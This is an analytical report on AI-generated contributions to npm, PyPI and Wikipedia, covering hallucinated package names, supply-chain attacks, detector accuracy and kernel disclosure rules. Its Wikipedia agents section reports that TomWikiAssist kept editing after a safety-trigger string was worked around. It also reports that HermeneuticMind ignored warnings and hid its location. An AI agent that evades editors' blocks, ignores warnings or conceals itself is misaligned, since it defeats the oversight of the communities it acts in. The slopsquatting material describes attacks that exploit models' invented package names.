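To estimate AI's share of npm packages, Staltz counted those with an em dash in their README, the file that describes what a package does. AI tools use em dashes unusually often. The share of packages with one rose from about 5% to over 30%, or from roughly 2,000 packages a month to 30,000. That increase equals nearly half of npm's growth. The estimate is rough because people also ask models to describe code they wrote themselves, and many AI-written READMEs have no em dashes.

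The rise came later on PyPI. Gallagher and Dimmendaal (2026), in *So where are all the AI apps?*, at first found no obvious effect of AI on the number of new packages and attributed the earlier spikes to spam and malware. They added an update because PyPI gained more than 25,000 new packages in March 2026, nearly twice as many as in March 2025.

Spam probably doesn't explain all of the recent growth. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) separately counts PyPI projects that released a second version within 90 days, which most throwaway packages never do. Growth in the number of these projects sped up after coding agents arrived in early 2025. The same happened on three smaller registries, but the best-fitting date for the change differed between registries, so the timing alone can't show that agents caused it.

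*How are AI agents used?* (2026) measured AI use more directly for one kind of package, MCP servers, which are small programs that connect AI models to outside tools such as databases. The share with signs of AI help in their first month of work rose from 6% of those created in January 2025 to 62% of those created in February 2026. People who build tools for AI are especially likely to use it, so the share for whole registries is probably lower.

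Many of the new packages may have hardly any users. Staltz tried to exclude these by counting only packages with at least 100 downloads a week, and still found that monthly additions had grown from about 3,000 to over 10,000. But Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that automatic copying and security scans alone give a new package 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, so some packages could pass Staltz's filter with almost no human users.

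### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In one case, a model apparently combined the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod, into "react-codeshift". Installing a nonexistent package normally fails, but anyone can register the unused name and decide what the next person who follows the model's advice will install. Security researchers call it slopsquatting when an attacker does this.

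*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, was the first large measurement of how often AI models recommend packages that do not exist. The researchers gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. Of the 2.23 million packages recommended, 19.7% did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, which anyone can download and run.

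An attacker needs a false name that will come up again, and many of them did. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced a false name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%.

The 19.7% rate is probably higher than users would have seen. Only 7% of the models' output contained an install command, so the researchers also asked each model to list the packages that its code or the task required. A model may invent more names when asked for a list than when writing code. The models are also old: the researchers chose them in January 2024, and they included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

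Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same tasks to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, was within the range of the commercial ones. GPT-4 Turbo had a rate of 3.59% in the older study, which would suggest almost no progress since then, but the two results aren't strictly comparable because Churilov took names directly from the code and its install commands instead of asking for lists.

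All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models. Churilov suggests that the models learned these names from the same tutorials or extend naming habits in the same way.

None of the five is among the strongest models available in late 2026, and Churilov tested them without tools. An agent that can search the registry before it writes an install command should make fewer of these mistakes. Small models that people run on their own computers are still much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found hallucination rates from 16% to 48% for eight of them, and found that giving them information to look up reduced the rate.

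Models also tend to accept a false package name from a user. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models went along with a request for help with an npm package that didn't exist. When asked about another nonexistent package, the model with the lowest error rate in the study said it came from Microsoft, which would make a reader less likely to check.

### Have invented names caused harm?

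An attacker asks popular models many programming questions, notes which nonexistent packages they recommend, publishes malicious code under one of those names and waits for people to install it. *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) points out that registries' logs of failed requests show which nonexistent packages people are trying to install, so registries could reserve the most requested names before attackers do.

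The best-documented case ended harmlessly. In October 2025, someone added 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents to a public repository. At least two of the files told agents to run react-codeshift, a package name that no one had registered. People copied the files without testing them, and by January 2026 the name was in 237 repositories. Eriksen, a security researcher, then registered the name with an empty package. After the first day, it got one to four downloads a day. Eriksen attributes these to AI agents following the instructions, but with so few downloads, automatic scanners could account for some of them.

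Churilov checked 2,282 invented package names about six months after the models produced them and found that 25 (1.1%) had been registered. One of these had contained malware, and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the files in the other 22, so they could include attacks, legitimate projects and names that researchers had reserved. Models also suggested at least 23 names under which registries had previously found and removed malware.

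Attackers seem to have used the method in at least one real campaign. PhantomRaven, which the security company Koi uncovered, began in August 2025 and involved dozens of malicious npm packages, some with names like those that models invent. None of these cases includes an identified person who installed malware because an AI recommended it. Such victims would be hard to find, since download records don't show where a user got the package's name.

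Some reports have blamed AI too quickly. In August 2026, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) linked hundreds of malicious npm packages to names invented by AI models. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* describes names that combine a few fixed terms, such as "bigops" and "bnpl", with other words. A short script could produce such names, and Sonatype gives no evidence that any model had recommended them.

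### A flood that needed only scripts

The largest known flood of npm packages came from people seeking cryptocurrency rewards and had little to do with language models. Tea.xyz rewards open-source developers with cryptocurrency tokens, partly according to how much other packages rely on their work. People exploited it by publishing huge numbers of near-empty packages that listed one another as dependencies. Each package contained a small file that linked it to a cryptocurrency account.

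Researchers had found about 15,000 such packages by April 2024. A later count found roughly 80,000 from 18 accounts, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign*. Amazon's researchers had identified more than 150,000 by 12 November 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*. At the time, npm normally gained that many new packages in nearly four months.

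Ordinary scripts were enough to flood the registry with packages. OSV's *MAL-2025-168805* (2025), a public record of one of these packages, describes files with names like "autopublish.js" that generated more packages under random names and published them. AWS mentions AI only as a tool its researchers used to detect the flood. The packages cluttered the registry and took up storage, but they did not steal passwords or damage computers.

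Floods like this also inflate statistics about malicious packages. Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* puts the total found so far at 1.8 million, but that includes abuse of the registry itself, so not all of these packages were attempts to break into computers.

### What can registries stop?

Automatic scanning is the best way to check large numbers of packages, but attackers can adapt to it. The "Flooding Dropper" packages from August 2026 all did the same thing, but the attacker slightly changed the function names and web addresses in each one to avoid exact matches. npm had begun scanning new packages in July, yet people could still install these, so the scan evidently missed some.

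AI-written packages may also make malware scanning harder. The developer of a malware scanner for PyPI reports in *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly* (2026) that many recent packages are entirely AI-written and set off false alarms. Someone has to check each alarm, so growth in harmless packages can leave reviewers less time to look for attacks.

Removal works well once somebody has found a package, but it is slow when an attacker uses many accounts. In the August campaign, each account published only a few packages, so npm couldn't stop the attacker by closing one account. A strict limit on how much each account may publish would hardly have affected this attacker either, though it would have hindered the 18 accounts that published about 80,000 tea.xyz packages, more than 4,000 each.

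Naming rules have worked better than one might expect. PyPI refuses some names and treats certain spelling variants as the same name. Churilov sent PyPI more than 100 names that all five models had invented, and PyPI's security team found that an outsider could register only 41. On npm, Socket found that 12 of 18 names were available. When npm removes malware, it can put an empty package in its place, which stops anyone else from taking the name.

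Name rules can't help when the wrong name belongs to a real package. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) describes how a model asked for a tool to extract tables from PDF files may recommend "tabula", which formats text tables and was last updated in 2012. The right package is "tabula-py". Developers therefore have to check who publishes a package and what it does, as well as whether it exists.

PyPI recommends a cooldown of a few days, which would have protected users from the poisoned LiteLLM releases. But a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so a sensible rule should exempt them. Malicious code can also come from outside the registry. PhantomRaven's packages downloaded theirs from another server during installation, so a scan of the registry would not detect it. A May issue of the newsletter *this week in package management* (2026) describes new npm settings that let users block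 these outside sources.

### Attacks through trusted accounts

Some of the most serious attacks don't depend on the number of submissions. The Shai-Hulud worm, which first appeared in September 2025, stole developers' passwords and access tokens, then used them to publish infected versions of packages those developers maintained. A second version followed on 24 November. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Zapier/Ai-Actions-React package* (2025) describes one of the infected packages, whose malicious code ran before installation had finished. Users had good reason to trust these packages, and reducing the number of AI-written submissions would not have protected them.

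An attacker may not need to steal a password to publish a malicious package. In August 2026, someone published ten malicious versions of a package with 671,000 downloads a month by exploiting its automatic release process. According to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again*, any GitHub user could start a release that ran their unverified code by opening one pull request and writing "npm publish" in a comment.

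The release process had permission to use Trusted Publishing, a system in which a registry accepts uploads from a project's automated process, so nobody has to store a password that could leak. It confirms where an upload came from but not that the code is safe, as William Woodruff argues in an article summarised in a July issue of *this week in package management* (2026). A flaw in Trusted Publishing on npm also left more than 1,500 packages open to attackers, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026). The approval step in npm's staged publishing would help against both hijacked release processes and stolen passwords, if the maintainer notices a release they didn't start.

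Approval by a maintainer would not have stopped the attack on xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, because the attacker was a maintainer. Someone using the name Jia Tan sent useful changes for about two years and gradually gained the right to publish releases. In February and March 2024, that person released two versions with a backdoor that could have given an attacker control of many servers. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and found the backdoor before it had reached most stable versions of Linux.

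The xz attack took years of work and did not depend on a flood of submissions. But it succeeded partly because the project had a single overworked maintainer, whom several accounts had pressed to accept help. If AI-written submissions exhaust more maintainers, more of them may be willing to hand over control to a stranger who offers help.

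## How much of Wikipedia is written by AI, and do its sources support it?

Detectors, programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text, have flagged about 5% to 20% of new Wikipedia pages, depending on the date and whether drafts are counted. The share for the whole encyclopedia is much smaller. The amount of AI-generated text is a less serious problem than its references, which usually lead to real publications, but often to ones that don't contain what the article says.

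### Estimates for new pages

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) examined 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. It used two detectors, each set to flag about 1% of articles from before March 2022, when few people wrote with language models. GPTZero, a commercial detector, flagged 156 of the new articles (5.4%), and Binoculars, an open-source one, flagged 96 (3.3%). Subtracting the expected 1% of false alarms from GPTZero's result gives an estimate of 4.4%.

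The researchers treat this as a lower bound because detectors also miss AI-written text. Most of the flagged articles were probably AI-written. The two detectors both flagged 45 of the new articles, compared with about five expected by chance, and none of the older articles was flagged by both.

Flagged English articles had about a third fewer footnotes per sentence than new articles in general, and far fewer links for their length. Of the 45 that both detectors flagged, eight promoted a business, website or other organisation, and eight pushed a political viewpoint. One described a British estate that was for sale. The moderator who deleted it noted that nearly all its reference links were dead and that one was labelled "fictional". But some of the 45 came from people who seemed to know a lot about a narrow subject, such as fungi or snakes, and used AI to help write. Those articles were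 often well structured and cited good sources.

The 2024 figure is now mostly out of date. WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteer editors who find and repair AI-written text, later worked with Pangram, which makes another detector. They estimated that AI wrote about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15–16% in early 2026.

AI use on Wikipedia almost certainly grew after August 2024, but probably by less than the factor of four these figures suggest. The later estimates come from a different detector and include drafts, many of which never become articles, so the share among pages that readers normally see could be lower. The small fall in early 2026 may mean that people pasted in less AI text, or that they got better at disguising it.

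None of these figures measures AI's share of the whole encyclopedia. The English edition has roughly seven million articles. If users created 1,000 a day and AI wrote 20% of them, a year would add 73,000 AI-written articles, about 1% of the total, even if nobody deleted any. This calculation leaves out AI-written paragraphs that people add to older articles. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* estimated from article text that language models had had an impact of about 1% in certain subject categories. The two percentages measure different things, so their match is a coincidence, but both are far below 20%.

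More recent evidence comes from the warning banners that editors can place on any page they suspect of containing AI-written text. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) collected every such banner on the English edition from October 2024 to September 2026, and found 11,882 on 11,780 pages. Editors placed about 190 a month before December 2025 and more than 900 a month from then on.

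Three editors placed about 70% of the tags, so the count depends heavily on how much time a few people had. But the number of editors placing tags rose from 128 in June 2026 to 163 in September, and the most active editor's share fell from 53% to 25%. Morgenstern and colleagues did not test whether the tags were right. The increase shows that editors suspected AI more often and were willing to say so, which may have happened even if the amount of AI text stayed the same.

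### What Wiki Education found when it checked the references

The most detailed evidence on accuracy comes from Wiki Education, the nonprofit that trains new editors. Most of its participants are students who edit Wikipedia as coursework, and it brings in about 19% of new active editors on the English edition. In 2025 its chief technology officer, Sage Ross, ran the AI detector Pangram on all 3,078 new articles that participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them (5.8%). All 178 were created after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and the flagged share grew each term after that.

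About half of Wiki Education's staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles by hand. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that only 7% of the articles had invented sources, although the staff had expected to find them. More than two-thirds of the articles failed verification, meaning they cited real sources that looked relevant but did not contain the claims attributed to them. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every sentence with a reference failed verification.

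Two-thirds of 178 is about 119 articles, or nearly 4% of everything the participants had created. Wiki Education staff moved recent articles back to the students' draft pages, cut others down to a few reliable lines and proposed the worst for deletion. Other editors then removed the deletion proposals from several articles that Wiki Education considered beyond repair. Wiki Education says its staff spent far more time on the repairs than the students had probably spent on writing.

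The audit did not check any articles that Pangram had not flagged. Students who write every word themselves also misread sources and cite the wrong page, so the audit doesn't show how many of the failures were due to AI. I find it hard to believe that ordinary carelessness would leave almost every cited claim in an article unsupported, but checking 178 unflagged articles as well would have settled the question.

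From the autumn of 2025, Wiki Education taught participants not to paste chatbot text into Wikipedia, checked their edits with Pangram in near real time, and emailed anyone whose text was flagged. Pangram raised 1,406 alerts in the second half of the year, of which 314 were for live articles and most were for exercises and drafts. Wiki Education supported 6,357 new editors that autumn. About 5% of participants triggered an alert in a live article, compared with the 25% or so that Wiki Education had expected from the earlier trend.

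Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), a July update, reports results for the student programme only. The share of student text flagged as AI-generated peaked in spring 2025 and then fell to just above 10%. That last figure is higher than the 5% figure largely because it includes text that never reached a live article.

The training and alerts probably helped. The students' rate fell in the same term that cleanup volunteers were finding AI in about 20% of new pages elsewhere, so there is no sign that everyone had stopped using chatbots. But there was no comparison group of students without the training, and students who know that a detector checks their work have a reason to disguise AI text. Wiki Education acknowledges it has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses.

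Staff now remove flagged text from live articles and ask the student to quote the source passage that supports each claim. Students who can do this may restore the text, whether or not they used AI. The rule also moves much of the checking from staff to students, who should have done it before adding the text.

### Real sources that don't support the sentence

Someone added AI-written paragraphs to the Wikipedia article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*, citing publications in German and French. Both publications exist, but they are off topic, and the French one is about a different organism. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the cleanup project, gives this as an example of what volunteers have to look for.

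Suppose one of the paragraphs had said the beetle was nine millimetres long. A patroller who searched for the French publication would find it, and might reasonably move on to the next page. To discover the problem, the patroller would have to open the publication, read enough French to see which organism it describes, and look for the measurement. The length might be correct, but a reader couldn't use the reference to check it, and the next editor may leave the number alone because it appears to have a source.

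Ross told a panel in September 2026 that current models can write accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that connecting a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down". Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, told the same panel that he had found a reference problem in every piece of student text that Pangram flagged in his courses. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) also reports his observation that chatbots tend to use free websites rather than authoritative books and paywalled research.

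These comments suggest that the problem persists in models newer than those in the 2025 audit. They are weaker evidence about the best current models, because nobody on the panel reported a controlled test and students may be using free models. A model that opens each source, finds the supporting passage and quotes it should do much better than one that writes the paragraph first and adds references afterwards.

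The table compares this failure with an invented source and with a reference that goes wrong during translation.

| What is wrong | Example | What a checker has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The source does not exist | 7% of the articles that Wiki Education checked | Search for the source |
| The source exists but doesn't support the claim | The beetle article | Obtain the source and read it |
| The translation changes or adds a reference | An article on a French election | Compare it with the original article, then read the source |

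An invented source is the easiest of these problems to catch, though a missing web page may only mean that a link has expired. As models get better at citing real publications, checking whether a source exists becomes less useful, and articles can look more reliable without being so.

In an interview that IEEE Spectrum published on 21 October 2026, Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of WikiProject AI Cleanup, said that volunteers now examine edit histories and references as well as looking for stock phrases. According to 林, another volunteer has built an AI tool that compares claims with their sources. Lebleu said that the tool still makes mistakes, but it could save volunteers time by showing them which references to open first.

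### Errors added in translation

AI-assisted translations can contain errors, although translation looks like a safer use of AI because the model starts from an article that people have already written and sourced. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a nonprofit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models, had published more than 1,500 articles before editors began finding errors in them.

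Lebleu checked the first few translations on a list and found errors in some of them. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that some articles had swapped sources or gained sentences with no source. The article on the 1879 French Senate election had gained paragraphs with unrelated sources. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye, a French noble family, cited a specific book page for the family's origin, but that page did not mention the family.

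Lebleu took the first translations on the list instead of choosing suspicious ones, so the result is more informative than a collection of complaints. But a handful of articles is too few to estimate an error rate for all 1,500. Some wrong page numbers may also have been copied from the original article, which someone would have to check by comparing the two versions.

For one task, improving the opening sections of articles, OKA told people not to change any content unless they had checked the chatbot's output. The working conditions made careful checking less likely. A job advertisement offered translators $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, with an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on size. A translator working 40 hours would have two to eight hours for each article. Two hours might be enough for a short biography but not for a long article whose references are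 in books.

Jonathan Zimmermann, OKA's founder, told 404 Media that translators are paid by the hour and have no fixed quota. He said their work includes checking the text against its sources, and he blamed some of the worst cases on individuals who worked unusually fast. OKA has since added a second language model that compares each finished translation with the original. This should catch added sentences and swapped references, but it won't catch bad references that were already in the original.

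Wikipedia's editors restricted OKA's translators but did not ban the project. A translator who receives four valid warnings within six months for text that fails verification will be blocked after one more example. Editors may then delete that translator's work without checking each article, unless an experienced editor takes responsibility for it. Zimmermann would prefer the same standard for everyone. I think the stricter rule is fair for an organisation that pays people to add articles in bulk, because volunteers have to do any checking those people don't do.

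### An AI agent with its own account

In these cases a person put the AI's text on Wikipedia, but in the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing by itself. It was an AI agent running on Anthropic's model Claude through a program called OpenClaw. Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, operated it, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026).

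The agent edited articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created articles, including ones on Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight, two approaches to making AI systems safer, and on Long Bets, a project for public predictions. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes the Long Bets article as a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert one. Patrollers recognised the writing as AI-generated and raised the matter on 6 March.

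When an editor asked, the agent replied that it was an AI. It then disclosed this on its user page, where it also accepted responsibility for checking the accuracy and sources of everything it added. Lebleu blocked the account because Wikipedia doesn't allow unregistered bots, according to ForkLog. Gizmodo reports that the block was indefinite and came before the English edition's stricter guideline on AI-written text.

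Editors had also tried to stop the agent by posting a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features. This worked once, but when an editor tried it again about a week later, the agent carried on, apparently because its operator had changed the code. The agent used its talk page, the one page that blocked users can usually still edit, to complain about the editors' conduct, and lost access to that page too. It then published blog posts about the dispute.

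Much of the press coverage was about the complaint and the blog, but the account's editing is more relevant here. Wikipedia's older bot rules were mainly a response to programs that make many edits very quickly. TomWikiAssist worked at about the pace of a person, so a speed limit would not have stopped it. Editors blocked it for being an unregistered bot. Neither that block nor the notice on its user page is evidence of whether its articles were accurate.

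On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. The account had made AI-generated edits to a range of articles, ignored warnings and hidden its location by connecting through other people's home internet addresses. Editors blocked it as well. The Wikipedian considers neither account sophisticated or hard to catch. However, known cases are bound to give that impression because they exclude agents that nobody noticed.

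### How much AI text survives?

Patrollers remove a lot of the AI-generated text. Most of the 45 articles that both detectors flagged in 2024 had a warning from a moderator or a bot, and moderators later deleted several. Editors noticed TomWikiAssist within a week. When Wiki Education's staff went to undo flagged student edits in late 2025, other Wikipedians had sometimes already undone them. Administrators can also delete the most obvious AI-generated articles without the usual discussion, under a policy described in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*.

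The articles in Wiki Education's audit had stayed up until its staff went looking for them, and some were more than a year old. Whitney Lew James, who teaches writing at the University of Notre Dame, reported at the September 2026 panel that students had also triggered alerts by unknowingly copying AI-written passages from existing articles to work on. Even when an editor adds a warning banner, the text stays in the article until someone deletes or repairs it.

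These findings are compatible if patrollers mostly catch what they can see quickly. A new article with a chatbot's formatting and a promotional tone is easier to spot than a neutral paragraph with real references. Wiki Education found that most of the edits it removed had seemed acceptable at first glance. If that is typical, the AI text that remains is mainly the kind that takes longest to check, and removing the rest makes AI text on Wikipedia look better but not necessarily more accurate.

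Edit histories alone aren't enough to calculate a survival rate for unverified AI-generated text. They record which account changed which words and when, but not whether a person or a model wrote the words or whether anyone opened the source. Even if a paragraph has stood unchanged for a year, nobody may have read it carefully.

The tags that editors leave are of limited help. Only about half of the tags that Morgenstern and colleagues collected gave a reason. By August and September 2026, 30% to 45% of all tags gave only a link as the reason, often to the noticeboard where volunteers discuss suspected AI text. A researcher who later reads such a tag can't tell whether the editor found a false reference or just disliked the style.

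Deletion also makes AI text harder to measure, because only administrators can normally read a deleted page's history. A sample taken a year after pages were created misses the deleted ones and so underestimates how much AI text arrived, while a sample of brand-new pages includes many that patrollers will soon delete. Brooks and colleagues collected their articles soon after users created them, and moderators had already deleted some by the time the study came out.

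## Can AI-written contributions be detected or labelled?

The best detectors can now identify unedited AI-written English prose with few false alarms. They do worse on other languages, on text that a person and a model wrote together, and on code. Labels make detection unnecessary, but most depend on the contributor's honesty. Even a truthful label only shows where a contribution came from, so a maintainer who learns that a model wrote a bug fix still has to check whether it works.

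### Wording, pasted text and classifiers

The simplest clue is wording. Wikipedia's volunteers keep a public list of phrases and formatting habits that chatbots overuse, and patrollers use it to find sentences worth checking. The list is only advice because people also use these phrases, as 林 notes. Some leftover text is much stronger evidence, such as a chatbot's reply to its user that someone pasted in with the article.

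The way text is added can also show that it came from a chatbot. Since 24 September 2026, the visual editing tool on the English Wikipedia has checked for long pasted passages that carry source information from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. It offers to remove the passage and prompts the user for a reason if they keep it. The check works only if the source information is copied with the text, so it would miss a chatbot's answer that someone retyped. Patrollers who find one suspicious passage can also check the same person's other recent edits.

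Trained classifiers, such as GPTZero and Pangram, learn from examples of human and AI text and then score new text. General-purpose language models can also act as detectors. The strongest ones almost never mistook human writing for AI writing when *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested them on 9,687 English documents known to be written by people.

### How many flags are right?

A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-written text that it flags. Its specificity is the share of human-written text that it clears. The share of articles it flags differs from the share that AI wrote, because the detector misses some AI text and raises some false alarms:

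flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 80 of 1,000 new articles, or 8%. The true share of AI-written articles is then (0.08 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 6.8%. The detector correctly flags about 61 of the 68 AI-written articles and wrongly flags about 19 of the 932 that people wrote, so about 77% of its flags are right.

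The same detector's flags are much less reliable where AI text is rare. If AI wrote only 10 of the 1,000 articles, the detector catches nine and wrongly flags about 20 of the other 990, so only about 31% of its flags are right. A researcher can still adjust the total for these errors, but a patroller who deleted every flagged article would mostly delete human-written ones.

The correction needs accurate values for both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. Brooks and colleagues used a detector that flagged 5.4% of new English Wikipedia articles in August 2024, and they subtracted the expected 1% of false alarms to get 4.4%. The formula gives 4.9% if the detector caught 90% of the AI-written articles and 6.4% if it caught 70%. Both estimates are above 4.4%, so they reasonably described that figure as a lower bound.

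### Accuracy on text

In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 200 human-written texts in a sample and all of the texts that the researchers had generated with three recent models. But 200 texts are too few to show that false alarms are very rare. A detector that wrongly flagged 1.5% of human text would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 200. If AI wrote 1% of articles, about 60% of the articles that such a detector flagged would be human-written, even if it caught every AI-written one.

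*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested Pangram 4 and an openly available detector on 20,100 web pages from a control period, when no AI text was expected. It also tested both on a collection of non-English texts.

| Detector | Control pages flagged | AI text caught in the non-English test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram 4 | 2 of 20,100 (0.01%) | 70.8% |
| Open model | 1,593 of 20,100 (7.9%) | 36.3% |

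Even if AI had written only 1% of similar pages, about 99% of Pangram's flags would be right, given its false alarm rate. Someone who used the open model without a correction would estimate that AI had written 8% of pages from a time when it had written almost none. The last column matters for the smaller language editions of Wikipedia, where even the better detector might miss more than a quarter of the AI text.

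Old web pages may be an easy test for AI detectors, because detectors learn from similar human text. *Frontier models need only one text* found that the false alarm rate rose on newer writing. Some of these apparent false alarms could be correct, since nobody can be sure that a person wrote a recent article without AI help. This problem will get worse as reliably human text from the current year becomes harder to find.

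Researchers also disagree about how to label text with mixed authorship. *Frontier models need only one text* counts any human draft that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even though the lightest edits in one of its test sets changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold. A volunteer who asks a chatbot to fix the commas in a paragraph could get a different label under each definition.

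A detector's false alarm rate also depends on which verdicts count as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false alarms when it counted only GPTZero's "AI" label. The rate was about ten times higher when it also counted "mixed" and accepted less confident verdicts. Counting "mixed" sharply raised Pangram's rate too.

Detectors can disagree on more ordinary cases. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 news articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI-written and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero agreed on 88.2% of them. In 108 of the 118 disagreements, Pangram labelled the article AI-written and GPTZero labelled it human. Both detectors raise few false alarms in other tests, so GPTZero was probably missing AI text, but comparing two detectors can't establish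 which is right.

People who write formally may be more likely to be falsely accused of using AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that scores from both detectors rose with the share of academic vocabulary and long words, with correlations of about 0.3. Language models do use more of these words, which partly justifies the higher scores. But encyclopedia articles are formal by design, so a detector that is accurate on casual web pages may not be as accurate on them. Even though the detectors have improved, Wikipedia is therefore sensible not to allow speedy deletion based on a high detector score alone, a policy 林 describes.

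### Accuracy on code

Code gives a classifier fewer clues than prose does. A programming language's grammar determines much of what a programmer types, automatic formatters remove personal habits of layout, and many fixes are only a few lines long. Daniotti and colleagues, who estimated AI's share of new Python code, got good results by training a classifier on whole functions in one language, but those are much easier to judge than a two-line change in an unfamiliar project.

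*An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code* (Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues, 2025) found that existing detectors performed poorly on code and did not transfer well to new settings. The best detector built for the study reached an F1 score of 82.55 out of 100, which combines the share of AI code caught with the share of flags that are right. *Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) also found that detectors trained on a narrow range of code did badly on other languages and kinds of program. Many were easy to fool by asking the code-generating model to write more like a person, although training the detectors on a few such examples largely fixed this.

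After correction, these results are good enough for rough estimates across millions of functions, but maintainers who relied on the detectors to judge individual pull requests would make many mistakes. Newer detectors may be better, but the models whose output they have to recognise have also improved.

### What each kind of label proves

A label can come from the contributor, the coding tool, the build system or the language model. Each kind gives different information about where a contribution came from.

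| Record | What it shows if genuine | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure line | The contributor says that AI helped | Whether unlabelled contributions also used AI |
| Human sign-off | A named person takes responsibility | Whether that person read or tested the change |
| Agent Trace | A tool recorded that AI wrote certain lines | Whether the record is complete and unaltered |
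| Signed commit | Someone with a certain key signed exactly this code | Who or what wrote it |
| Build attestation | Which source code and build process produced a package | Whether the source code is safe |
| Watermark | A certain model probably produced the text | Whether text without a watermark is human |

### The Linux kernel tries disclosure

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, tried voluntary disclosure in 2026. From 6 January, they asked in the kernel's documentation that people who used AI tools add an "Assisted-by" line to each commit, naming the tool and the model. They removed the request on 13 October, according to *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026).

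At first hardly anyone added the line. LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, counted 31 labelled commits in version 7.0. In July, Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, wrote on the developers' mailing list that the first test release of version 7.2 had 706, about 5% of the total. By the seventh test release of version 7.3, about 10% of 18,533 commits had the line, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). The increase could mean that more people were following the rule or that more people were using AI. Developers believed actual AI use was much higher, but nobody had a reliable figure.

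Corbet recalled two reasons for asking which model a contributor had used. Maintainers could find the commits that might be affected if a court ruled that a model's output infringed copyright, or if a model turned out to be prone to a particular security flaw. He did not know whether either use would ever matter. Other developers objected that the names gave AI companies free advertising in the kernel's history. Later that month, Corbet circulated a proposal to shorten the line to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). The kernel was using this form by October, according to Linuxiac. The shorter line does not advertise any company, but maintainers also cannot use it to find commits made with a particular model.

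Jeff Layton, another developer, proposed dropping the rule in early July because not everyone followed it and its purpose was unclear. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, objected in an exchange that Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) quotes. He said that knowing a model had helped would let him review the patch accordingly, and that the line was already useful in the parts of the kernel he maintained. At least one maintainer was deleting the lines before accepting patches, which made the record less complete even when contributors were honest.

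The maintainers decided to drop the requirement at a meeting in Prague on 8 October, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Kroah-Hartman had come to support the change. The main argument was that so many people left the line out, deliberately or because they had not heard of it, that reviewers could learn nothing from its absence.

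Maintainers still want to know how a patch was made. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes an LWN report as saying that contributors should put this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. Kubernetes similarly requires disclosure but forbids lines in the commit that credit an AI tool, according to another message in the July discussion. Reviewers get the information when they need it, but the code's permanent history does not include it. To recover it, researchers would have to search old messages and match them to commits.

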